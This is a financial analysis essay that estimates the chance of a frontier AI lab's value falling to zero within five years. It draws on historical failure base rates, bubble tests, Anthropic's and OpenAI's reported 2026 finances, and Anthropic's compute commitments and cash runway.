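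Internet companies had a wider spread of outcomes. The Nasdaq index, which included most of them, lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Amazon's shares fell 94%, from a close of $106.69 in December 1999 to $5.97 in September 2001. The company had sold about €690 million of bonds in February 2000, a month before the market peaked, which helped it survive the years when new funding was hard to get. Its shares passed their 1999 high in 2009, and by May 2017 they had gained 49,000% since the company went public, according to *Amazon's 49,000 percent gain* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2017).

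A forecaster who said in December 1999 that Amazon was absurdly overpriced would have been right for almost ten years. Under the model question's five-year rule, the recorded loss would have been about 60%, because the shares had partly recovered by the end of 2004.

### Which group does a frontier lab belong to?

A lab fits several of these groups, and the starting probability depends heavily on which one the forecaster picks.

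Roughly 5% to 12% of companies that listed in the US from 2000 to 2009 were wiped out within five years, according to an estimate that combines two sources. BusinessDay reports a study by Dartmouth professors of all 29,688 companies that listed in the US between 1960 and 2009. Five years after listing, 92% of the pre-1970 companies had survived, compared with only 63% of those from 2000 to 2009. But the other 37% may include companies whose owners sold at a good price. In Bessembinder's data, shareholders lost everything on about 14% of all the stocks that left the exchanges and about 33% of those that the exchanges removed. Multiplying each of these rates by 37% gives the estimate.

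Few companies are worth more than $1 trillion. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) lists nine large technology and chip companies above that level in March 2026, and none has been wiped out. Nine cases are too few to show that the failure rate is low. If each company had a 28% chance of failing, independently of the rest, there would still be a 5% chance that none failed (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). The list also leaves out companies that had already fallen below $1 trillion. PetroChina, for example, was briefly worth about $1 trillion after it listed in Shanghai in November 2007, when only a small fraction of its shares could be freely traded. It lost about three-quarters of that value within a year, though it is still in business.

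The trillion-dollar mark also means less than it once would have. At its peak, WorldCom made up a little over 1% of the US stock market's value, and a company with the same share today would be worth somewhere near $1 trillion. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Best investments over the last 100 years?* (2026) quotes Bessembinder on how well extraordinarily large companies have done lately, but he refers to a period of only nine years.

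| If a lab counts as | Closest evidence | What happened over roughly five years |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up | 788 dot-coms (Goldfarb and colleagues) | About half closed |
| A newly listed company | US listings of 2000–2009 (BusinessDay) | 37% gone, perhaps 5–12% wiped out |
| An ordinary listed company | US shares, 1926–2016 (Bessembinder) | About 5% wiped out |
| A trillion-dollar company | Nine companies in March 2026 (Sarkar and Wells) | None wiped out, but too few cases and too short a record |
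| A heavily committed builder | Six fibre companies around 2000 | Four wiped out |

The start-up figure is the least useful for the two big labs. Most of the 788 dot-coms were tiny, and none had nearly as much cash as Anthropic. Anthropic is newly listed, but the typical newly listed company is small and obscure, so 5% to 12% is probably too high for Anthropic. Comparing it with the other trillion-dollar companies understates the risk, since most of them had made large profits for years before they reached that size.

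The fibre builders, like the labs, promised enormous sums on the strength of a demand forecast, and this is the most worrying similarity between them. But the fibre builders borrowed to build networks they owned, while the labs mostly sign contracts to rent computing power. The six companies were also picked with hindsight from an industry famous for its bankruptcies, so their record will overstate the danger.

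A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that one lab's value falls to zero within five years is therefore between 5% and 10%, before any adjustment for the lab's own accounts. The fibre companies' history is a reason to raise that estimate if the lab's commitments turn out to work like debt.

### Statistical tests for bubbles

Some economists try to detect bubbles from the price alone. The best-known method is that of Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, published in 2015. It looks for "explosive" growth, in which each rise tends to make the next one bigger. The central equation predicts today's value from yesterday's:

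yₜ = μ + δyₜ₋₁ + (terms for recent changes) + error

Here y is the price, or often the price divided by dividends, and μ is a constant. If δ equals 1, the series is a random walk, meaning that it moves up and down unpredictably from wherever it was yesterday. If δ is above 1, the series feeds on itself. At δ = 1.02, a gap between the series and its starting path doubles about every 35 periods. The test then runs as follows:

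1. Choose a date and estimate δ from a stretch of data that ends on that date.
2. Divide (δ − 1) by its margin of error. A large positive result suggests explosive growth.
3. Repeat this for every possible starting date that leaves enough data, and keep the largest result.
4. Simulate thousands of random walks, put them through the same steps, and find the value that only 5% of them exceed.
5. Move to the next date and start again. A bubble "begins" when the result first rises above the simulated value and "ends" when it drops back below. Very short episodes don't count.

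An older version, by Phillips, Yangru Wu and Yu, skips the third step and always starts from the first observation. It works for a single bubble but can miss a second one, because the first is still in the data.

Sarkar and Wells modified the older test because they were concerned that wild price swings can look like explosive growth. Their version allows for volatility that changes over time and sets separate thresholds for a bubble's beginning and end. They applied it to daily prices of twelve large technology and chip companies. Over 2022–2026, the older test detected explosive behaviour in eleven of them, and the new version detected it in six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and Palantir.

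The paper dates the start of TSMC's bubble to September 2025 and of Alphabet's and Micron's to October 2025. All three were still under way when its data ended in 2026. It gives two slightly different sets of dates for Nvidia's bubble, which began in late 2023 or early 2024 and ended in the late summer of 2024. It found no lasting episode at Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, and none in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026.

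The test gives only limited evidence of a bubble. Micron was the only company whose 95% range for δ was entirely above 1. Changing how the test handles volatility removed the bubble finding for five of the eleven companies, so another reasonable change might remove it for more. The test also can't be used on the labs, which have too little price history.

### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for work on how markets set prices, doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. Calling a price too high requires a model of the right price, and if the market price differs from the model's, either may be wrong. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) applies this argument to AI. A share may look expensive because it is mispriced, or because the analyst left out future growth or misjudged the risk.

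Explosive-price tests never calculate a fair price, but they rely on the assumption that fundamental value would not grow explosively by itself. A company whose profits double every year can have an explosive share price without a bubble. Sarkar and Wells tested prices without comparing them with profits, and they count it in their method's favour that Nvidia's episode began around a surprisingly good earnings report. But one would also expect good earnings if the price was simply following the business.

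Wang and Chen concede that they cannot overcome Fama's objection, so they require several kinds of evidence at once, such as a price far above estimated value, explosive growth, extreme optimism and weak revenue. This makes a false alarm less likely, but the signs could still all be misleading if the technology is about to pay off.

Greenwood and colleagues have a better reply because they use Fama's own definition of a bubble, an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". They test whether anything visible during a run-up predicts what comes next, without estimating fair value. Fama is right that the rise alone does not predict low average returns, but run-ups ended worse when volatility was increasing, companies were issuing many new shares, prices were accelerating and young companies were outperforming old ones. Fast sales growth did not distinguish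 the American booms that crashed from those that didn't.

It is hard to blame this on the model, because investors would then have to be knowingly accepting poor returns on unusually risky shares. However, forty run-ups, many of them parts of the same few booms, are a small sample for testing a long list of warning signs. Several signs still held up after a correction for the number tried, and some reappeared in the international data.

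Even a perfect bubble test would not show how far prices will fall. It measures how fast a price has been growing, not how far it stands above fundamental value, and it leaves out the company's cash and debts. Nvidia's episode "ended" in 2024, but its share price reached $147 that November, and by March 2026 the company was worth about $4.5 trillion. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the Nasdaq bubble to April 1995, when the index stood a little above 800. At its lowest point after the crash, in October 2002, it was still above 1,100.

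## Whether revenue can support the prices

The base rate of 5% to 10% doesn't reflect what any particular lab earns. Anthropic has now published its accounts, and newspapers have obtained some of OpenAI's figures. Comparing these figures with what each lab would have to earn to justify its price gives a first reason to raise or lower the estimate.

### How to read a lab's revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company has earned in a period for services it has already delivered. Annualised revenue, or the "run rate", is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts an annualised $65 billion into about $5.4 billion a month.

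The two measures can differ widely when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's recognised revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion. Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, and the research firm Sacra estimates that the annualised figure reached $80 billion by the end of October. At a market value of $1.76 trillion, Anthropic is therefore valued at 50, 26 or 22 times its sales. Each ratio is correct, but comparing companies is misleading unless their ratios use the same measure of revenue.

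Companies also choose which period to scale up, which can be a quarter, a month or even a single day, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI declined to tell her which it uses. Some companies annualise bookings, which are orders taken but not yet fulfilled, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. A short period magnifies unusual purchases. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, mentions a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month. Scaling up that month would add $6 billion to Anthropic's annualised revenue, even if the customer never spent that much again.

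Most of the labs' customers haven't promised to keep paying. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from charges for usage and 21% from subscriptions. According to Sacra, customers had signed contracts at the end of September for $13.8 billion of future services, less than one quarter's revenue. Anthropic had promised its suppliers about $895 billion, mostly for computing power.

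### Anthropic's accounts

The third-quarter figures first appeared on 2 November 2026 in Anthropic's amended prospectus, *S-1/A-1*. The table combines them with figures from the earlier quarters. Some first-quarter entries are published totals minus the other quarters.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss | Computing costs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
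| First quarter | $4.7bn | 132% | about −$1.7bn | about 72% |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | 144% | +$974m | 48% |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | 47% | −$567m | 58% |

Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic's growth also slowed in dollars. It added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue between the first and second quarters and $5.4 billion between the second and third.

Aswath Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, gives three reasons for the slowdown: OpenAI won market share, Anthropic ran short of computing power, and some businesses switched to cheaper open models. A shortage of computing power would worry shareholders least, since it means that customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply. Nobody has published how much each reason contributed, but Anthropic bought about $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power during the quarter,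 which suggests that demand exceeded what its cheaper long-term contracts could serve.

That purchase was also the main reason for the operating loss. An operating profit or loss is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and revaluations of securities. Damodaran, writing before the third-quarter figures came out, noted that computing costs had dropped from more than 250% of revenue to 48%. They then rose to 58%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports another cost of about $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. The charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

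Anthropic prefers an "adjusted" margin, which leaves out the cost of the donations and of the shares it gives to staff. That margin fell from 19% to 15%. Leaving out the staff shares is hard to justify, because they dilute the other owners. These shares probably account for about $1.1 billion of the third-quarter adjustment.

### The $104 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, three times its revenue. Of that loss, $94.3 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar securities, and $8.5 billion came from other items outside operations. The operating loss was only $1.3 billion.

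A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a start-up $1 billion and can take 100 million shares instead of repayment, which are worth the same amount at $10 a share. If the share price rises to $50, the note is worth $5 billion because the lender would choose the shares. If the company records the note at its current value, it reports a $5 billion liability and a $4 billion loss, even though it has paid no cash and the loss arose only because its shares became more valuable. If the share price then fell, the company would report a gain.

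This happened to Anthropic on a large scale as its valuation rose sharply during 2026. Amazon had invested $8.0 billion through such notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports a loss of $42 billion for 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge from the same effect.

When Amazon converts its notes into shares, it will dilute the other shareholders, but the fully diluted share count already includes those new shares. Anyone who values Anthropic on that count and also deducts the $94 billion counts the notes twice.

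Even careful readers can misread these accounts. Damodaran put the first-half operating loss at over $8 billion, apparently by subtracting the note charge from the net loss. EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026) gives the operating loss as $693 million. Cash flow is a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills. Operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, whereas they used about $2 billion a year earlier.

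### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI is in a weaker position, although the evidence is thinner. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own target, an implied target of about $62 billion. Forlini and *OpenAI verfehlt interne Umsatzziele deutlich* (trend.at, 2026) both relay these figures, which come from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI had expected in October and November.

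The Journal's sources partly blame the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. But OpenAI didn't release it until mid-November, so it can't explain a weak October. Two flat months are also a short period for judging a company whose revenue was running at only $23 billion a year in the first quarter (about $5.7 billion for the quarter, according to a report that Augment cites). OpenAI told Forlini that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising sales were growing quickly.

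OpenAI's losses are a bigger problem than the stall. Augment cites an operating margin of about −122% for the first quarter, meaning the company spent $2.22 for every dollar of revenue and lost about $7 billion in three months. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned. Someone familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is all cash, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate.

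### Working backwards from the price

Readers can turn a share price into a rough revenue target. For Anthropic, one starting point is its fully diluted value of $1.76 trillion at the first close on 19 November. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) rounds this to $1.8 trillion. Suppose investors want a 10% annual return, and in five years the shares will sell for 25 times yearly profit, a plausible price for a large company that is still growing.

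1. After five years at 10%, the company must be worth $1.76tn × 1.1⁵ = $2.83 trillion.
2. At 25 times profit, it must earn $2.83tn ÷ 25 = $113 billion a year.
3. If it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue after all costs and tax (a net margin of 25%), it needs $113bn ÷ 0.25 = $454 billion of revenue.
4. From $68 billion, that requires growth of (454 ÷ 68)^(1/5) − 1 = 46% a year.

The calculation leaves out dividends and assumes that Anthropic issues no more shares. If the share count grew by 3% a year, the profit and revenue targets would be 16% higher. The result also depends heavily on the margin and the multiple of profit, and nobody knows what either will be.

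| Price in five years | 15% net margin | 25% net margin | 35% net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 times profit | $1,260bn (79% a year) | $756bn (62%) | $540bn (51%) |
| 25 times profit | $756bn (62%) | $454bn (46%) | $324bn (37%) |
| 35 times profit | $540bn (51%) | $324bn (37%) | $231bn (28%) |

The margin and the multiple will probably move together. A price war would lower the margin, and investors would then also pay less for each dollar of profit. If Anthropic came to dominate a profitable market, both would rise. The top-left and bottom-right corners are therefore more likely than they would be if the two were independent.

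The required growth also depends on the date chosen, because Anthropic's share price has moved so much. Under the central assumptions, revenue would have to grow 38% a year to support the low of 25 November and 53% a year to support the record close of 3 December.

OpenAI is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Faisal, after lowering an earlier target. Under the central assumptions, that valuation would require annual revenue of $322 billion in five years, or growth of 45% a year from $50 billion. At its March valuation of $852 billion, the required growth is 34%. A 25% margin would be much harder for OpenAI to reach than for Anthropic, because OpenAI is still making large losses.

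Growth of 46% a year from such a large base would be very unusual. Apple's revenue grew by about 29% a year in the five years after it reached $65 billion in 2010, and Amazon's by about 24% a year after it reached $61 billion in 2012, but Nvidia's more than doubled in the year after it reached $61 billion. Anthropic could also reach the target with uneven growth, such as 100% in the first year, then 60%, 40%, 25% and 20%. Sacra's estimates for July and October imply growth of 23% in three months, a pace that would more than double revenue in a year, so the first year's growth looks achievable, but growth in the later years can't be predicted with any confidence.

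Professional estimates vary more than the figures in the table. PitchBook (2026), a data firm, calculated that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. PitchBook put Anthropic's margin at about 44% in the second quarter and estimated that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%. The research firm New Constructs is far more pessimistic. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reports the firm's view that a price of $2 trillion required Anthropic to earn twice Nvidia's profits by 2035, and that Anthropic might be worth $144 billion. That isn't much more than the $132 billion of cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of September.

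In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Ludovic Phalippou (2026) argues that the inputs to a valuation matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product hardly existed a few years ago. He values Anthropic at under $1 billion, without a cash-flow model. His objection to precise valuations is sound, but it applies just as much to his own very low one.

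The same calculation also shows how far the shares would fall if Anthropic's business disappointed. Suppose that its revenue never rises above $68 billion, its net margin settles at 10%, and investors pay only 15 times profit. The company would then be worth about $102 billion, which is 94% less than $1.76 trillion, a severe loss but not a total one. At the same multiple, a 99% loss would mean a market value of $17.6 billion and annual profit of only about $1.2 billion. Since Anthropic has more than $200 billion in cash after its listing, its value could fall that low only if investors expected the cash to go to suppliers and lenders or be used up by years of losses.

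### The cheap-AI argument

Two well-known sceptics argue that the labs cannot earn anything like the required profits. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, concentrates on prices. Gary Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, a cognitive scientist and no relation to the bet described earlier, concentrates on competition and costs. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

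1. Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are good enough for almost all work.
2. Customers will therefore switch to them, or the labs will have to cut prices to keep those customers.
3. No lab can stay ahead for long, because all of them use similar techniques and similar data.
4. Training and running models will remain expensive, so the labs will never make lasting profits.

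Baker illustrates the second step with a calculation. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 50 cents per million output tokens for small models (a token is about three-quarters of a word). To earn $500 billion at that price, they would have to sell a billion billion tokens a year, enough for 75 trillion twenty-page papers.

AI agents would use most of those tokens while working, so people would not read them. Even so, Baker has a point about the volume. Sacra describes a biology project in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. At that rate, using a billion billion tokens a year would take about 11 billion agents working around the clock. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for its Opus 5.5 model, and at that price the same revenue would take about 270 million agents. These figures are rough, since they ignore separate charges for input and some agents use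 far more tokens than others. But they show why his conclusion depends on the labs being unable to charge more than 50 cents per million tokens.

Baker also writes that the labs need more than $1 trillion of revenue a year to be profitable. That can't be right, because Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter on revenue of $11.6 billion. His figure makes more sense as an estimate of the revenue that would justify the share prices. Under the central assumptions above, the two labs together would need about $776 billion, and with lower margins they would need more than $1 trillion.

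### Are cheap models good enough?

The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading labs' models by some months. According to Damodaran, the number of businesses that spend more than $1 million a year on Claude rose from under 100 to 1,900 in a year, although cheaper models were available throughout. That growth is evidence against Baker's view that "almost no one has any use" for the labs' most advanced models.

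His price comparison also exaggerates the gap, because it compares a flagship model with a lightweight one. He notes that good AI is available for about 1% of the $40 that a leading American model can cost per million output tokens. In the price ranges he quotes, which he got from Google's Gemini, the most expensive Chinese models cost $6 and the leading American ones cost $10 to $40, or about two to seven times as much.

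For a short task, even a hundredfold difference in price may not matter. A twenty-page paper takes about 13,000 tokens, which cost 65 cents on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, at $50 per million, and less than one cent on the cheapest Chinese model Baker mentions. If Fable's better paper saves an office worker a minute or two of corrections, it is worth the extra money.

Price matters much more when agents work for hours. If all 210 million tokens in the biology project had been output, they would have cost $10,500 on Fable 5.1 and about $100 on the Chinese model. Most were probably input, which is cheaper. The labs are counting on this kind of work for growth, but Landymore reports that many companies have set tighter spending limits or now use cheaper Chinese models for part of their work. The coding company Cursor built one of its own models on a Chinese open-weight model, according to Sacra.

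The premise is partly right. Cheap models can do a lot of what customers paid the labs for a year ago, so the labs keep their revenue only if customers find new work that needs the better models. So far they have, but the spending limits suggest customers are getting choosier.

### Do prices fall and advantages disappear?

Prices are falling. Anthropic estimates that cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.4% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. If that happened every quarter, prices would fall by about 13% a year, and usage would have to grow by about 68% a year for revenue to grow by 46%. So far this looks like an ordinary price decline for a technology business, far from a collapse to 50 cents. Deeper cuts forced by competitors would be much more serious.

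Marcus has a stronger case on competition. He argued in 2023 that OpenAI would lose its lead, and Anthropic now appears to have higher revenue, although the two companies may measure it differently. Many businesses use both companies' models and move work between them when a new model comes out. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Sacra. Google and Amazon are also pushing into the market. Forlini cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, showing that Google's latest Neon model is gaining share.

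Losing a few big customers could seriously hurt Anthropic. The five largest provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none accounted for more than 10%. The share was about 21% in the third quarter, so Anthropic is becoming less dependent on them. It may also choose to give up some revenue, because it estimates that customers who break its rules provide 5% to 7% of the total.

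However, customers who leave one lab often go to another. OpenAI won market share while Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and Anthropic seems to have kept growing in October while OpenAI did not grow. Such fierce competition makes it more likely that one lab will fail but less likely that both will. Both would fail only if customers abandoned the labs altogether or prices fell so far that even the winner lost money.

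### Do profits ever come?

Customers will keep paying only if the models are worth the money to them. Marcus cites studies that found no return on companies' AI spending, and firms that replaced workers with AI and then hired people again. But Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Thousands of companies are unlikely to increase their spending that much for long without checking what they get for it. However, the 900% includes the second quarter's boom, so it may not reflect the newer spending limits. More direct evidence of benefits comes from the accounting firm PwC, which reports cutting an insurance process from ten weeks to ten days, but PwC sells services based on Claude and has an interest in the result.

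Marcus argues that no lab has ever been clearly profitable, except Anthropic in one quarter. He attributes that quarter to customers using as many tokens as they could and to heavy subsidies from Elon Musk. He also cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family of models cost $10 billion to develop. Since a model is out of date within months, a lab has to keep spending such sums, and an analyst who treats training as a one-off investment will overstate the lab's profits.

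The third quarter is harder for him to explain. Anthropic's growth had slowed and it was paying high prices for short-term computing power, but it would still have made an operating profit without the donation scheme. Those accounts include its spending on computing power for both training and serving customers. So "profits will never come" is too strong for Anthropic. It is closer to the truth for OpenAI, whose planned cash burn for 2026 nearly equals its annualised revenue.

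But a small operating profit does not support a price of $1.76 trillion. A net margin of 25% requires an operating margin of more than 30%, because the company has to pay tax. Anthropic's operating margin was 8%, even excluding the donation charge. So the sceptics could be right that the shares cost too much even if the labs do make money.

### The case for paying these prices

Optimists point first to how fast revenue is growing. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier. Landymore reports that David Yoffie, a professor at Harvard Business School, said "no company in history has grown so big, so fast". Yoffie meant this partly as a warning about how much investors now expect.

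Cautious forecasts have also done badly. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes internal projections of $70 billion in revenue by 2028. Anthropic's annualized revenue was close to that in the third quarter of 2026 and had probably passed it by October. The company made those projections while raising money, when it had every reason to be optimistic, and they were still too low. An analyst who used them to estimate a fair price would have badly undervalued the shares.

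Better models also widen the market. Once a model can work alone for hours, a customer's spending depends on how much work the company can hand over rather than how many employees have questions. Customers can then compare the model's price with wages. A lower price per token may increase total spending, because tasks that were too expensive become worth doing. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter despite the $600 million it lost to lower prices. We can't tell from one quarter how customers will respond to much larger price cuts, but the sceptics are right only if increased usage stops making up for lower prices, and that has not happened at Anthropic yet.

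Optimists expect margins to improve too. Anthropic says multi-year contracts for computing power cost significantly less than short-term ones. If such contracts had cut the price of the $5 billion of computing power it bought in the third quarter by 30%, Anthropic would have saved $1.5 billion, or 9% of revenue. In the projections that Futurum Group describes, gross margins rise from about 50% to 77% by 2028. At 77%, a company could spend more than 40% of its revenue on research, sales and administration and still have an operating margin above 30%.

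Long-term contracts for computing power are cheaper because the lab promises to pay whether or not customers turn up. This is a risk for the lab, because if customers cut back, its revenue from usage charges would fall at once, but it would still have to pay for the computing power. Damodaran notes that nobody has seen how spending on AI agents holds up in a recession.

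## What the labs have promised to pay for computing power

A data centre takes one to two years to build, so a lab has to commit to paying for most of its computing power before it knows how much it will sell. A lab can therefore go bankrupt even when its sales are growing fast, if they grow more slowly than it planned.

### How a one-year delay can ruin a lab

Suppose a lab has $50 billion of annual revenue, expects that to double every year, and wants to spend half of it on computing power. It expects $200 billion in two years, so it orders capacity that will cost $100 billion a year. If the growth comes a year late, revenue will be only $100 billion when the payment is due. The lab will have to spend all of it on computing power and use savings to pay for salaries and everything else.

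The same arithmetic works for any rate of growth:

computing bill as a share of actual revenue = planned share × expected yearly growth factor

If the planned share is 50%, a one-year delay raises it to 62.5% for a lab that expected 25% growth, to 100% for one that expected to double, and to 500% for one that expected to grow tenfold. A slow-growing company would have a bad year but survive such a delay, while a very fast-growing one might not.

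In an early 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why a lab that expects extremely powerful AI soon doesn't buy more computing power. Amodei answered by discussing the tenfold case (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was running at around $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually, a pace that would take it to $1 trillion in two years. Amodei said he could not buy $1 trillion a year of computing power on that expectation, because the company would go bankrupt even with $800 billion of revenue. "If I'm just off by a year in that rate of growth", he said, or if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt."

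Amodei's arithmetic is right. After a year's delay, Anthropic would have $100 billion of revenue to pay a $1 trillion bill, and with fivefold growth it would have $250 billion. He was explaining why he had not ordered that much computing power, though out of context the remark sounds like an admission about Anthropic's finances. Anthropic has since promised a total of about $900 billion over almost twenty years, with about $71 billion due in the first year. Its revenue has roughly kept up with the tenfold pace so far.

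Ordering too little also hurts a lab, because it has to buy expensive short-term capacity, and customers who can't get enough may go to a rival. But a lab can usually survive lower margins and some lost customers, so it makes sense to err on the side of ordering too little. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, meaning sales he would expect to beat about nine times out of ten. Outsiders can't check his forecasts, but if they are good, the plan is prudent, though it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance that sales will fall short.

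### What Anthropic has promised

Press reports from October and November 2026 put Anthropic's commitments at between $542 billion and $900.9 billion, mostly because the reporters counted different things. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) starts from $417 billion of deals in the first public prospectus and adds $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) includes chip leases and gives a total of up to $750 billion. Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion in its amended filing of 2 November and $900.9 billion in the next one, on 10 November.

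Anthropic disclosed the minimum it owes each of the three big cloud companies, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the terms. The table also includes the other large items from Forlini's account.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms for getting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
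| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, and Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | to 2029 | Either side can end the first deal, worth about $45bn, with 90 days' notice |
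| Landlords of "Anthropic Direct" data centres | $125.2bn, excluding interest | five-year leases | |
| Everything else | roughly $375bn | to 2045 | |

The last row is the total minus the other rows. It is approximate because the SpaceX figure is a maximum and the amounts come from filings a few weeks apart. Much of it is probably for Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to run its own data centres in buildings that partners provide and manage. Smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda account for some of the rest.

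The three cloud minimums come to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total, and using less computing power would do little to reduce what Anthropic owes under them. The share it can't cancel is probably well above 31%, because leases usually bind the tenant too. But at least one of the SpaceX deals is much less binding than its headline value suggests.

The $900.9 billion doesn't include the cost of the extra capacity from Google for 2028 to 2031, which, according to Sean, Anthropic left out of its table of obligations. Including it would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

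By the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted to pay it $13.8 billion, about 1.5% of what it has promised its suppliers. According to Kahn, the company is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum.

### When the payments fall due

Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments runs to 2045, so the total is a poor guide to whether the company will run out of money in the next five years. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and EconoTimes puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

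On 30 September Anthropic had quick access to $146.6 billion: $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and an unused credit line of $14.8 billion. The November listing and the private sale to business partners raised about $117.5 billion more before fees. The total is about $264 billion, enough to pay the first year's bill more than three times without selling anything.

The table below compares the payments with three revenue paths, which start from the third quarter's annualised $68 billion. It rests on these assumptions:

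1. After the first year, Anthropic pays the remaining $380.9 billion due by the end of 2030 in equal instalments, or about $117 billion a year.
2. Other cash costs, such as salaries and marketing, take 27% of revenue. In the third quarter they came to about $4.5 billion, leaving out employees' shares and the donation charge, which used no cash.
3. If the promised payments come to less than half of revenue, Anthropic buys extra computing power to bring its bill up to half. This happens only on the fastest path, from the third year.
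4. Anthropic raises no more money, and tax, interest and the cost of the listing are zero.

Each cell shows revenue for the period, followed by the cash left at the end of it.

| Period | Payments due | Flat revenue | 25% growth | 60% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2027 | $71bn | $68bn; $243bn left | $85bn; $255bn left | $109bn; $273bn left |
| Year to September 2028 | $117bn | $68bn; $175bn left | $106bn; $216bn left | $174bn; $283bn left |
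| Year to September 2029 | $117bn | $68bn; $108bn left | $133bn; $196bn left | $279bn; $347bn left |
| Year to September 2030 | $117bn | $68bn; $40bn left | $166bn; $200bn left | $446bn; $449bn left |
| October to December 2030 | $29bn | $17bn; $23bn left | $52bn; $208bn left | $178bn; $490bn left |
| **Cash runs out** | | **2031** | **Not by 2030** | **Not by 2030** |

If its revenue never grew again, Anthropic could still pay its bills until about May 2031, assuming payments continued at $117 billion a year. If payments dropped to the average for 2031 to 2045, about $30 billion a year, its cash would never run out. Payments in 2031 will probably be somewhere between the two, since several of the large contracts end in the early 2030s.

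This is much more comfortable than you would expect from a headline figure of $900 billion, but the result is sensitive to the assumptions. The next table keeps revenue flat and changes one or two other assumptions.

| Change to the flat path | Cash runs out |
|---|---|
| None | May 2031 |
| The $451.6bn does not include the first year's $70.7bn | June 2030 |
| Anthropic also pays Google $137.5bn for extra capacity, evenly over 2028–2031 | March 2030 |
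| Revenue halves to $34bn and other costs stay at $18bn a year | October 2029 |
| Revenue halves and Anthropic also pays for the extra Google capacity | May 2029 |

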